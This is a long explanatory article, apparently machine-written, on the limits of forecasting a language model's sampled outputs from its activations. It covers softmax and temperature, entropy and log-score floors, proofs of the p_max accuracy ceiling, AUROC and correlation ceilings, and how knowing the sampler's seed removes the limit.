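# Accuracy ceilings for forecasting the sampled outputs of language models

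## What is being predicted when a language model samples its output?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually picks one at random, in proportion to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. Researchers nonetheless try to forecast a model's output before it is generated, often from the numbers inside the network. They may forecast whether the model will refuse, whether it will call a tool (ask outside software to do something), or which option it will end on in a multiple-choice test. One motive is early warning. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) describes predictors that forecast, before the first output token,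 that a model will abstain from a question or break a required format.

Random sampling limits how often a forecast of a language model's output can be correct. Whether this limit applies, and how high it is, depends on what is being forecast.

### One step of generation

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, works through a single step with numbers small enough to check by hand. In its example, a customer-support agent has the prefix "refund order please". A prefix is the prompt plus any tokens the model has already generated. The network turns each position in the prefix into a list of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer. These internal numbers are the model's activations. A mechanism called attention lets each position take in information from earlier ones, so the activations at the last position can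 reflect the whole prefix, not just the word "please".

The last position is the one that matters for the next token. The network multiplies its final activations by a learned matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and adds a learned constant. The result is one raw score per token, its logit. In the toy example the final activations are just 1.0 and 0.5, and the row for the token `lookup_order` holds 2.0 and 1.0, with a constant of zero, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three tokens in this tiny vocabulary, `escalate_case`, `ask_clarify` and `deny_request`, get 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (Real vocabularies run to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a real model would need several tokens to spell out any of these names.)

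Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting outside the network. A low temperature concentrates probability on the token with the highest logit, and a high one spreads it out. The same four logits give quite different odds:

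| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| `escalate_case` | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| `ask_clarify` | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| `deny_request` | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. Software that accepts a temperature of zero usually takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

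Many systems also cut off the unlikely tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that text sampled from the full distribution tended towards gibberish, and they blamed the tail: tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. Their remedy, nucleus or top-p sampling, ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales what is left so that it sums to one. With p = 0.8 and a temperature of 1, the support agent keeps only `lookup_order` and `escalate_case`. Their probabilities, 0.637 and 0.202, become 0.759 and 0.241. (The older top-k rule keeps a fixed number of tokens instead.)

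People who use a model through a company's servers cannot always choose these settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k can fail with an error on the company's Claude Haiku 5.5 model. Probabilities still govern the output in that case, but the user cannot use these settings to change them.

Chance enters only at the sampler, the step that turns the model's probabilities into one token. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, and the probabilities after temperature and top-p are 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. The sampler gives A the interval from 0 to 0.7, B the interval from 0.7 to 0.9, and C the rest, up to 1. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and returns the letter whose interval contains it, so 0.34 yields A and 0.93 yields C. In practice, the number comes from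 a pseudo-random generator, whose draws follow from a starting number, the seed. When a model writes a longer text, the software appends the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the whole computation.

Everything before the draw is arithmetic. Given the same weights (the numbers the network learned in training) and the same prefix, the network computes the same activations, the same logits and, at the same settings, the same probabilities. Some networks add randomness to their layers during training, but Hydari and Iqbal note that standard practice is to switch this off when the model is in use. Shared servers can introduce small rounding differences between runs, which matter for exact reproducibility but are set aside here. The random number plays no part in producing the activations, so someone who could read all of them for the A/B/C question might recover 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 exactly and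 still not know which letter would appear.

### Many texts, one outcome

Most people who forecast a long answer want to predict some feature of it, such as its final multiple-choice letter, a refusal, or a tool call, rather than its exact tokens. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the model, and its outcome is the value of that feature. The outcome distribution gives the probability of each outcome for a particular model, prefix and set of decoding settings.

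For a single-token answer, the outcome distribution is the distribution that the sampler draws from. For longer outputs, it is harder to work out. The possible outputs form a tree with the prefix at its root. Each branch adds one possible token and carries the probability of that token given everything on the path above it. A rollout is a path from the root to a leaf, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the way. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different 20-token continuations.

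Many of those paths end in the same place as far as the outcome goes. In an example from Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, a model asked for the capital of Scotland may output "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" or "It is Edinburgh". The probability of an outcome is the sum over all the paths that share it:

P(outcome) = Σ P(rollout), over all rollouts with that outcome

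The sum has 10⁹³ terms, too many to add up, so researchers estimate it by sampling. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) generated many completions from the same point in a text, used a language model to extract the final answer from each, and combined the answers into a distribution weighted by token probabilities.

The forecaster decides which outputs count as the same outcome, and the choice is not always obvious. Two polite refusals in different words are presumably one outcome. But Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent that writes a database query, where one run selects customers whose status is "active" and another selects those whose status is "active" or "pending". The two queries have nearly the same text but return different customers.

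A single number for how uncertain a distribution is will be useful here, and the standard one is entropy. An event of probability p carries a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits: zero if it was certain to happen, one bit for a fair coin landing heads, and more for rarer events. Entropy is the average surprise:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

For the A/B/C question, the surprises are 0.515, 2.322 and 3.322 bits. Their average, weighted by the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, is 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.157 bits (the terms shown are rounded). The average would be 1.585 bits if the three letters were equally likely, and zero if the model always answered A.

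Entropy over texts and entropy over outcomes can be very different. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and outputs "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three texts is 1.36 bits. Merging the two that mean the same thing gives outcomes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the third text also meant Paris, the entropy over texts would still be 1.36 bits, but the entropy over outcomes would be zero.

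The same thing happens in real reasoning models. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) follows one of OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's solutions to a math competition problem, restarting the model 16 times from each of many points to see whether it still reached the right answer. A rule that selected ten points by the uncertainty of the next tokens placed six of them in a stretch where the wording could still vary but the answer, as far as the restarts showed, was already settled.

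The opposite mismatch also occurs. Bigelow and colleagues point out that the last few tokens of an answer are often nearly certain given the text before them, even when that text could easily have been different. A model asked for the current British head of state might first write that the year is 2021, which makes "Queen Elizabeth" almost certain to follow. If it had sampled 2024, it would have named King Charles. A high probability on the final token is therefore weak evidence of how certain the answer was when the model began. An outcome distribution is always conditional on a particular prefix, and it changes as the prefix grows. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) resamples after every reasoning step and can locate the point at which a spread of possible behaviours narrows to one.

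### Three things a forecast can be about

Researchers usually forecast from a model's activations by training a probe, a small model that takes those activations as input and predicts some target. Reports on probes do not always make clear whether the target is the outcome of one run, the most likely outcome, or the outcome distribution.

The outcome of one run is the letter the sampler returns, which varies from run to run in the A/B/C example. A predictor that always guesses A will be right 70% of the time in the long run, and no predictor can do better on average without access to the random draw.

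The most likely outcome depends only on the model, the prefix and the settings, so it is A on every run. A predictor of this target can in principle be right every time, however uncertain the individual runs are. But the target is rather uninformative, because it is the same for a prompt on which the model answers A with probability 0.99 as for one on which it answers A with probability 0.34 and B and C with probability 0.33 each.

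The outcome distribution is the full set of probabilities, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Like the most likely outcome, it is fixed, so a predictor can get it exactly right. Anyone who has the distribution can also tell which outcome is most likely, but knowing only the most likely outcome is not enough to work out the distribution.

An accuracy of 70% on repeated runs of the A/B/C question is therefore the best a predictor can expect when forecasting individual runs. If the predictor's task is instead to name the most likely outcome, the same accuracy would mean getting an answerable question wrong three times in ten.

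The targets nearly coincide when the model's behaviour is close to certain on every prompt, which makes some striking results hard to interpret. According to *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), before either of two reasoning models had generated any reasoning tokens, probes could predict whether it would call a tool, with AUROC above 90% on both benchmarks tried. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen case with a tool call above a randomly chosen one without.) If each prompt leads to the same decision on practically every run, the probe has found something fixed about the prompt, and sampling has little effect on the result. If decisions vary between runs of the same prompt, a score that high is much harder to reach. Distinguishing these cases requires more than one run per prompt.

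In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the distribution itself. They resampled a small Llama model from many points in its reasoning on ten algebra word problems, estimated the outcome distribution at each point, and trained a probe to predict that distribution from the model's activations there. On a measure of mismatch where zero is a perfect fit, their best probe scored 0.11, much better than the 0.85 scored by a baseline that put all its probability on the majority answer.

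The greedy answer need not be the most likely sampled answer, although researchers sometimes treat it as what the model would "normally" say. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Rome" with probability 0.4, "Paris" with 0.35 and "It's" with 0.25, and that "Paris" always follows "It's". Greedy decoding returns Rome, although 60% of sampled answers say Paris. Bigelow and colleagues found a real case with GPT-3.5, on a question whose correct answer was the actress Robin Tunney. Her name was the most likely outcome for the first part of the greedy text, but at the 34th token the outcome distribution collapsed onto a wrong answer, Mia Sara. A probe trained on greedy answers would learn to predict Mia Sara for this prompt, even though sampling from the start favours Robin Tunney.

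## Why can no predictor beat the sampler's odds, even with every activation?

The 70% limit on the A/B/C question holds because the sampler's random number is independent of everything the network computed before the draw. A predictor can learn the odds from the activations, but not the random number that selects the answer. The proof therefore applies to any predictor without access to that number, from a small probe to a system with unlimited computing power.

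### Guessing against an independent draw

Suppose that just before the sampler acts, a predictor knows the prompt, the model's weights, every activation, the logits and the decoding settings. These determine the outcome distribution, which in this example is 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. The predictor lacks only the random number the sampler will use and the seed that would reveal it.

The proof has to allow for random guesses to cover every possible strategy. Let the predictor guess A with probability q_A, B with probability q_B and C with probability q_C. Always guessing A is the special case q_A = 1. These probabilities can depend on the activations in any way, as long as any randomness in the guess is independent of the sampler's.

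Given all that information, the guess and the outcome are independent, so the chance that both are A is the product q_A × p_A. A guess is right when both are A, both are B or both are C. Adding the three cases gives

P(correct) = Σ qᵢ pᵢ

The q's add up to one, which makes this sum a weighted average of the p's. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so

Σ qᵢ pᵢ ≤ p_max

where p_max is the probability of the likeliest outcome. Always guessing that outcome reaches the bound exactly. The accuracy ceiling for a single prompt is therefore p_max, or 70% in the example. Information theorists usually state the result in terms of errors: for Feder and Merhav (1994), in *Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability*, the minimal error probability is one minus the largest probability.

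Randomising the guess cannot help, and it lowers expected accuracy unless the guesses are split only between outcomes that tie for first place. The shortfall from the ceiling is Σ qᵢ (p_max − pᵢ), so each guess moved from A to B loses 0.5 of a correct answer on average, and each guess moved from A to C loses 0.6.

Always guessing A is right with probability 0.70. Copying the sampler, by guessing A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, is right with probability only 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.1, where naming the more likely outcome is right 90% of the time and sampling a guess from the forecast is right only 82% of the time.

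A second run of a model is therefore a poor forecast of the first. A rerun with a fresh seed is a draw from the same distribution, so two runs agree on the A/B/C question 54% of the time. Running the model many times and predicting the most common answer, A, would be right 70% of the time, so the agreement rate between runs is not a ceiling on accuracy. The same confusion arises in research on human annotators. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, notes that people working with emotion datasets are tempted to set informal "human ceilings", even though earlier simulations had shown that agreement between annotators is not an upper bound on a model's performance.

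The proof also covers outcomes that depend on thousands of draws, such as the final answer of a long chain of reasoning. All of those draws come after the forecast and are independent of the activations at the time it is made. It may be impossible to calculate the outcome distribution in such a case, which would make the ceiling harder to reach but would not raise it.

### What the activations add

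Activations are closer to the output than the prompt is, but they contain no extra information, because anyone with the weights, the prefix and enough computing power could reproduce every one of them. Reading them directly does not change the sampler's odds, though it saves computation, which matters a great deal in practice.

The general principle, called the data-processing inequality, is that processing a signal can lose information about a quantity of interest but cannot create any. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses it to bound how much a model's output can reveal about the correct output for a task. Information passes from the prompt to an internal representation and then to the output, and neither step can add information about the correct output. Majumdar argues that this holds even when shortcuts in the network let later layers also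 use the original input, because whatever those layers use is still a function of the input and can be included in the definition of the representation. The same reasoning applies to forecasts of a model's own samples. A predictor given more layers, more token positions or any other stored intermediate result still has only functions of the same weights and prefix.

### From one prompt to many

A test normally contains many prompts. The predictor can make its best guess on each one separately, so the ceiling for the whole set is the average of the individual ceilings:

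accuracy ceiling = average over prompts of p_max

For three prompts whose likeliest outcomes have probabilities 0.99, 0.70 and 0.50, it is 0.73.

The accuracy ceiling is the largest answer probability for each prompt, averaged over prompts. Averaging the probabilities first and then taking the largest can give too low a figure. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" to two equally common types of prompt, and answers "yes" with probability 0.9 on the first type and 0.1 on the second. A predictor that can tell the types apart guesses "yes" for the first and "no" for the second, and is right 90% of the time. In the pooled data, "yes" and "no" each make up half of the answers. Using only those pooled frequencies would put the ceiling at 50%, which is the limit for a predictor that cannot tell the types apart.

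### The same limit for stated probabilities

Many predictors output a probability for each outcome instead of a single guess. The log score gives such a forecast a loss of log₂(1/r) bits, where r is the probability the forecast assigned to the outcome that occurred. The loss is one bit if that probability was 0.5 and two bits if it was 0.25. The log score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. The short proof of this also shows the lowest possible expected loss.

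If the true probabilities are pᵢ and the forecast is rᵢ, the expected loss is Σ pᵢ log₂(1/rᵢ). Since 1/rᵢ equals (1/pᵢ) × (pᵢ/rᵢ), the logarithm splits into two parts:

expected loss = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ) + Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/rᵢ)

The first sum is the entropy H of the outcome distribution and does not depend on the forecast. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

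What remains is to show that the divergence is never negative. The natural logarithm satisfies ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, because its curve touches the line t − 1 at t = 1 and lies below it everywhere else. Setting t = rᵢ/pᵢ gives

Σ pᵢ ln(rᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ (rᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ rᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≤ 0

where the sums run over outcomes that can actually happen. The left-hand side is the divergence with its sign reversed (and in different units), so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only when the forecast matches the true probabilities exactly.

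No predictor that cannot see the draw can therefore have an expected log score below the entropy. This score floor is 1.157 bits for the A/B/C question. A forecast of one third for each letter has an expected loss of 1.585 bits, or 0.428 above the floor. An overconfident forecast of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an expected loss of 1.403 bits. A forecast that gives A a probability of 1 has an infinite expected loss because B and C sometimes occur, even though its 70% accuracy is the highest possible without seeing the draw.

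For a set of prompts, the floor is the average entropy, which is 0.469 bits for the two types of prompt. A predictor that could not tell the types apart would do best by forecasting 0.5 every time, for an expected log score of one bit, 0.531 bits above the floor. A theorem in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) covers the general case. If a predictor works from a summary of the text so far that does not always determine the model's next-token distribution, even the best use of that summary has an expected log score above the floor. The excess is the average divergence between each true distribution and the blend of distributions that share the same summary. A more powerful predictor cannot remove this excess, because the summary does not distinguish between cases that need different forecasts.

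Kazemian and colleagues trained small transformers on a task where the best possible forecast has an exact formula. The task used cellular automata, grids of cells that update according to the states of their neighbours. Some of the rules were random, giving only the probability of each new state, and the network had to infer each rule from the example in front of it. They prove that, under the assumptions used to generate the rules, no predictor has a lower expected log loss than one that counts how often each state has followed the same arrangement of neighbours, with a small allowance for states that have not yet appeared. On random rules, their trained networks came within 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits) of this ideal predictor. Even the ideal predictor gets some cells wrong when the rule is random, so they report divergence for those rules and exact-match accuracy for deterministic ones.

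### Entropy does not set the accuracy ceiling

The entropy of a model's output determines exactly how predictable the output is under the log score, but it doesn't determine the highest possible accuracy. Feder and Merhav point out that two variables with the same entropy can have different minimum error rates.

Distributions with the same entropy can have different accuracy ceilings. A fair choice between two outcomes has one bit of entropy and a ceiling of 50%. If there are four outcomes, one with probability 0.811 and the other three sharing the remaining 0.189 equally, the entropy is still about one bit (0.999), but the ceiling is 81%. Accuracy depends only on the largest probability, whereas entropy also depends on how the rest is spread out. With 50,000 possible outcomes, about the size of a small vocabulary, a distribution with one bit of entropy can have a ceiling of 95%.

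What entropy does provide is a range. One end of it comes from Fano's inequality, which follows from asking about an outcome in two stages. Let e be the minimum error rate, 1 − p_max, and let M be the number of possible outcomes. The first question is whether the likeliest outcome occurred, and its answer has entropy h(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e)). If it did not occur, which happens with probability e, the second question is which of the other M − 1 outcomes did. That answer has an entropy of at most log₂(M − 1), the value when all of them are equally likely. Together the two stages account for the whole entropy:

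H ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1)

High entropy therefore guarantees a high error rate. The four-outcome example meets this bound exactly, because its three unlikely outcomes have equal probability.

The other end of the range limits how bad things can be for the best predictor. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved that

e ≤ H / 2

with H in bits and for any number of outcomes. For two outcomes, the proof amounts to looking at a graph: as the probability of the less likely one goes from 0 to 0.5, the entropy rises from 0 to 1 along a curve that bulges above the straight line between those points. On the line the error is exactly half the entropy, so above it the error is less than half. For more outcomes, they merged the likeliest outcome with one other. The bound applies to the shorter list that results, and it applies again to the choice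 between the two merged outcomes. Adding the two inequalities, with the second weighted by the probability of reaching that choice, gives the bound for the longer list.

(The history is less tidy than the names suggest. According to *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012), Fano proposed his inequality in 1952 and published it formally in 1961. Kovalevskij may have been the first to derive an upper bound on the error, in 1965, and several others, Hellman and Raviv among them, later found such bounds independently.)

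For the A/B/C question, the entropy of 1.157 bits and the number of outcomes put the ceiling between 42% and 71%. Feder and Merhav worked out the tightest bounds possible from the entropy alone, which raise the lower figure to 49%. Probabilities of about 0.486, 0.486 and 0.028 reach this lower bound. They have the same entropy as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but a ceiling of 49% instead of 70%.

Averaging over prompts can widen the range further. Suppose a set of yes/no prompts has an average entropy of half a bit. If every prompt has that entropy, the less likely answer always has a probability of about 0.11, so the ceiling is about 89%. If instead half of the prompts are certain and half are coin flips, the average entropy is the same but the ceiling is 75%. The average error in that mixture is exactly half the average entropy, so Hellman and Raviv's bound cannot be improved for averages of this kind.

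Entropy and accuracy agree at the extremes. When entropy is zero, the outcome is perfectly predictable, and when entropy is at its maximum for the number of possible outcomes, the outcome is as unpredictable as possible. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) relies on this link when it uses the entropy of the next bit to describe how hard that bit is to predict. The best predictor's error approaches zero as the entropy does, and one half as the entropy approaches one bit. Between the extremes, it is better to use the largest probability in the outcome distribution directly if the distribution is known. Inoshita uses the largest probability for emotion labels and reports Fano's bound only as a supplement, because Fano's bound is looser except for yes/no labels, where the two are equal.

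### Ceilings for AUROC and correlation

Studies of probes often report AUROC or a correlation coefficient instead of accuracy. Chance limits these measures too, but their limits, unlike accuracy's, depend on how much the outcome probabilities differ from prompt to prompt.

AUROC measures how well a score ranks "yes" cases above "no" cases, with ties counting as half. Suppose two prompts have probabilities a and b of a "yes", with a > b, and the model runs once on each. If exactly one run gives a "yes", the odds that it came from the first prompt are a(1 − b) to b(1 − a). The first number is larger by a − b, so ranking the first prompt higher is the better bet. A score equal to the true probability ranks every pair this way, so no other score can have a higher AUROC. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result on statistical tests, to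 prove the stronger result that at every false-alarm rate, no score identifies more of the "yes" cases than the true probability does.

The ceiling for the two types of prompt takes only a few lines. Of the "yes" answers, 90% come from the first type and 10% from the second, and for the "no" answers it is the other way round. A random "yes" and a random "no" therefore fall into one of three cases:

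- The "yes" comes from the first type and the "no" from the second, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The ranking is right.
- Both come from the same type, with probability 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The scores tie, which earns 0.09.
- The "yes" comes from the second type and the "no" from the first, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The ranking is wrong.

The highest possible AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. This equals the accuracy ceiling only because the example is symmetric. If every prompt had a 0.9 chance of "yes", the accuracy ceiling would still be 90%, but no score could have an expected AUROC above 0.5, because nothing would distinguish the prompts that happened to produce a "no".

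Medical statisticians know this problem because a patient's true risk of a stroke, like a model's probability of refusing, does not determine the individual outcome. van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, simulated 100,000 people, gave each a true risk and generated events that matched those risks exactly. Using the true risks as the score gave an AUROC of 0.67 when they followed a bell curve, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.93 when most were close to 0 or 1. An AUROC of 0.67 would usually be labeled poor to moderate, even though the score was perfect. Wray, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling*, argued similarly that even a genetic test that captured all of the genetic variance in a disease would have a maximum AUROC, set by how heritable and how common the disease is.

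A high AUROC does not guarantee good probabilities. *Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (2018) notes that any strictly increasing transformation of the true probability ranks as well as the probability itself. A probe that assigned probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to the two types of prompt would have the maximum AUROC of 0.90 and the maximum accuracy of 90%, but its expected log score would be 0.977 bits, about twice the floor of 0.469.

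For correlation, count a "yes" as 1 and a "no" as 0. Let s be the predictor's score, Y the outcome and p the true probability of a "yes". On any given prompt, Y differs from p only because of the draw, and that difference averages to zero whatever the score is. The covariance of s with Y is therefore the same as its covariance with p, which cannot exceed the product of the standard deviations of s and p. Dividing by the standard deviations of s and Y gives

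correlation ≤ SD(p) / SD(Y) = √( Var(p) / (K(1 − K)) )

where K is the overall share of "yes" answers. For the two types of prompt, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 each lie 0.4 from their mean, so SD(p) is 0.4. The outcomes are half ones and half zeros, so SD(Y) is 0.5. The highest possible correlation is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80. A limit of this kind, on the correlation with a noisy measurement, is often called a noise ceiling.

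The square of this ceiling, 0.64, is the share of the variance in outcomes that the true probabilities explain. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* uses the same ratio for disease risk and interprets it as the difference in average risk between people who get the disease and people who do not. In the example, the average true probability is 0.82 among runs that end in "yes" and 0.18 among those that end in "no", a difference of 0.64.

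Four sets of prompts show how differently the limits can behave:

| Probability of "yes" across prompts | Accuracy ceiling | AUROC ceiling | Correlation ceiling | Log-score floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for half, 0.1 for half | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.469 |
| 0.9 for all | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.721 |
| 1 for a quarter, 0 for a quarter, 0.5 for half | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.71 | 0.500 |

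A correlation of 0.58 or an AUROC of 0.83 could thus come from a mediocre probe on highly predictable prompts, or from a perfect probe on prompts whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A high AUROC can also mislead when the outcome is rare. If a model calls a tool half the time on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others, the AUROC ceiling is above 0.99, because telling the two kinds of prompt apart is enough to rank nearly every pair correctly. Yet no predictor can expect more than 50% accuracy on the prompts where a tool call is possible.

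### When a test score exceeds the ceiling

All of these limits apply to expected performance, the average over all the draws the sampler might have made. A particular test includes only some of those draws, so a predictor can exceed the limits by luck. Guessing A on ten runs of the A/B/C question will be right eight or more times about 38% of the time. The chance of scoring at least 80% falls to about 2% with 100 runs and to less than one in a billion with 1,000. The standard deviation of the measured accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n) for n runs, or 4.6 percentage points for 100 runs and 1.4 for 1,000.

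A predictor can get a perfect score on a short test without disproving the ceiling. Feder and Merhav observe that for any fixed sequence, some predictor happens to guess all of it correctly, but the same predictor may do badly on other sequences. They therefore judge predictors by their average performance over a set of sequences. The ceiling is also a limit on average performance, with each sequence weighted by its probability under the sampler.

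Luck becomes a bigger problem when researchers try many predictors and report the best. If 20 predictors guess independently at random on 100 prompts where the model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", each has an expected accuracy of 50%, but the best will typically score about 59%. That predictor's expected score on fresh runs is still 50%.

If a score stays above the ceiling as the number of runs grows, luck is no longer a good explanation, and something in the set-up must be wrong. Inoshita has a fixed rule that when a classifier beats the estimated ceiling by more than the confidence interval allows, the result is a sign of a problem rather than of superhuman performance. The ceiling may be poorly estimated, test labels may have leaked to the classifier, or the ceiling and the score may be for different quantities. All three problems can occur in forecasts of language models.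 A researcher may have estimated the outcome probabilities from too few runs. The predictor's input may include tokens generated after the supposed moment of the forecast, which already reflect some of the draws. Or the ceiling may be for individual runs while the score is for naming the most common answer.

A supposed ceiling can also be too low because it ignores information that the predictor has. *Measures and Limits of Models of Fixation Selection* (Wilming, Betz and colleagues, 2011) studied predictions of where people look in a picture. A common upper bound for these predictions came from how well the gaze of some viewers predicts the gaze of others. Wilming and colleagues slightly exceeded that bound by adding the particular viewer's habits to the prediction. The bound was for predictions of an average viewer, so they could exceed it without outguessing chance. The same would happen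 with a language model if a researcher calculated the ceiling from runs at a mixture of temperatures and then compared it with a predictor that had the temperature of each run.

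## What would raise or remove the limit?

The accuracy ceiling assumes that the predictor has no information about the sampler's random draw. Most computers do not strictly meet this condition, because their random numbers are only pseudo-random. One objection is therefore that if the seed fixes every draw, nothing in a model's output is irreducibly uncertain, and a good enough predictor could be right every time.

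The accuracy ceiling depends on what information the predictor is given. On the A/B/C question (probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1), a predictor that has the seed could reach 100%. A predictor that has only the activations is still limited to 70%, because the activations contain no information about the seed.

### How a seed becomes a token

The interval method of sampling lays the probabilities end to end and picks the token where a random number falls. According to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, most modern inference engines (the programs that run trained models), including the widely used vLLM, instead use the Gumbel-max trick, which gives each token the same odds as the interval method. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the trick is attractive because it can handle all tokens in parallel, while the interval method needs a running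 total over the vocabulary.

The generator first produces a number u between 0 and 1 for every token. The software turns each one into a noise value, G = −ln(−ln u), adds it to the token's logit divided by the temperature, and returns the token with the largest sum:

token = the i with the largest zᵢ / T + Gᵢ

Choosing the token with the largest sum selects each token with the correct probability. The token with the largest sum is also the one with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ) / pᵢ, where pᵢ is its probability. Each of these values has the same distribution as the waiting time until an atom with decay rate pᵢ decays. The chance that a given atom decays first is its decay rate divided by the total rate, which equals pᵢ because the probabilities add up to one.

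Suppose the seed leads to the numbers 0.35, 0.80 and 0.60 for the three answers. (At a temperature of 1, the logarithm of each probability can stand in for the logit, because the two differ only by a constant.)

| Answer | ln p | u | G | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.36 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.41 |
| B | −1.61 | 0.80 | 1.50 | −0.11 |
| C | −2.30 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −1.63 |

The model returns B. A predictor with the seed could do the same calculation and forecast B, while the best predictor without the seed would guess A and be wrong.

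Besides the seed, the predictor needs to know the generator, the sampling method, the order of the draws and the exact logits. Under the interval method, for example, the first random number, 0.35, would have produced A. A predictor with all this information can compute even a long text in advance. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) proves that each future token is a deterministic function of the text so far and the random numbers for the coming steps. It uses this to speed up generation by training a network that takes those random numbers as extra inputs and predicts several tokens at once.

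Karvonen and colleagues measured how much knowing the seed helps predict the output of real models. They wanted to check whether a company that rents out a model is running it as advertised, so they had one copy of a model generate text and a second copy recompute each token from the text before it. On matching hardware at a temperature of 1, the second copy reproduced 99–100% of tokens with the right seed and 76–85% with the wrong one, depending on the model. The wrong-seed figure is high because most tokens are nearly certain given the text before them. It is also an estimated lower bound on the single-token accuracy ceiling without the seed, because two independent draws never agree more often than the best guess is right.

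### Who could know the draw?

If a user chooses the seed or an operator logs it, only the computation required limits how accurately they can forecast the output. More often, the server picks a seed and nobody outside sees it.

A secret seed can still leak through the outputs. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and someone with a copy of the model could try them all, discarding each one that would have produced different answers from those observed. An answer to the A/B/C question carries 1.157 bits on average, so about 28 answers would leave roughly one candidate (32 / 1.157 ≈ 28). That person could then predict every later draw. The proof of the ceiling remains valid, but its condition is no longer met because the earlier answers give information about the next draw.

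Cryptographic generators are designed to produce output that no feasible computation can distinguish from true randomness, however much of it an observer has already seen. A 256-bit seed has too many possible values to find by trial and error. If the generator works as intended, no predictor anyone could build would beat the ceiling by more than a negligible margin. A hypothetical predictor with unlimited computing power and enough earlier outputs could exceed it.

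Some chips take their random numbers from physical noise, such as fluctuations in a circuit. A forecaster then has no seed to find and can't use earlier draws to predict later ones. But anyone who records the noise can replay it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this with text in the style of student writing. It stores the noise, changes the model's input and samples again with the same noise, so any difference in the text comes from the changed input.

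For a probe the choice of generator makes little practical difference, because a probe is far too simple to reverse-engineer even a weak one.

### The right noise with slightly wrong probabilities

A more realistic case falls between a predictor that has everything and one that lacks the seed. This predictor has the sampler's random numbers, but its probabilities are slightly off, perhaps because it uses a smaller or compressed copy of the model. How often will it name the right token?

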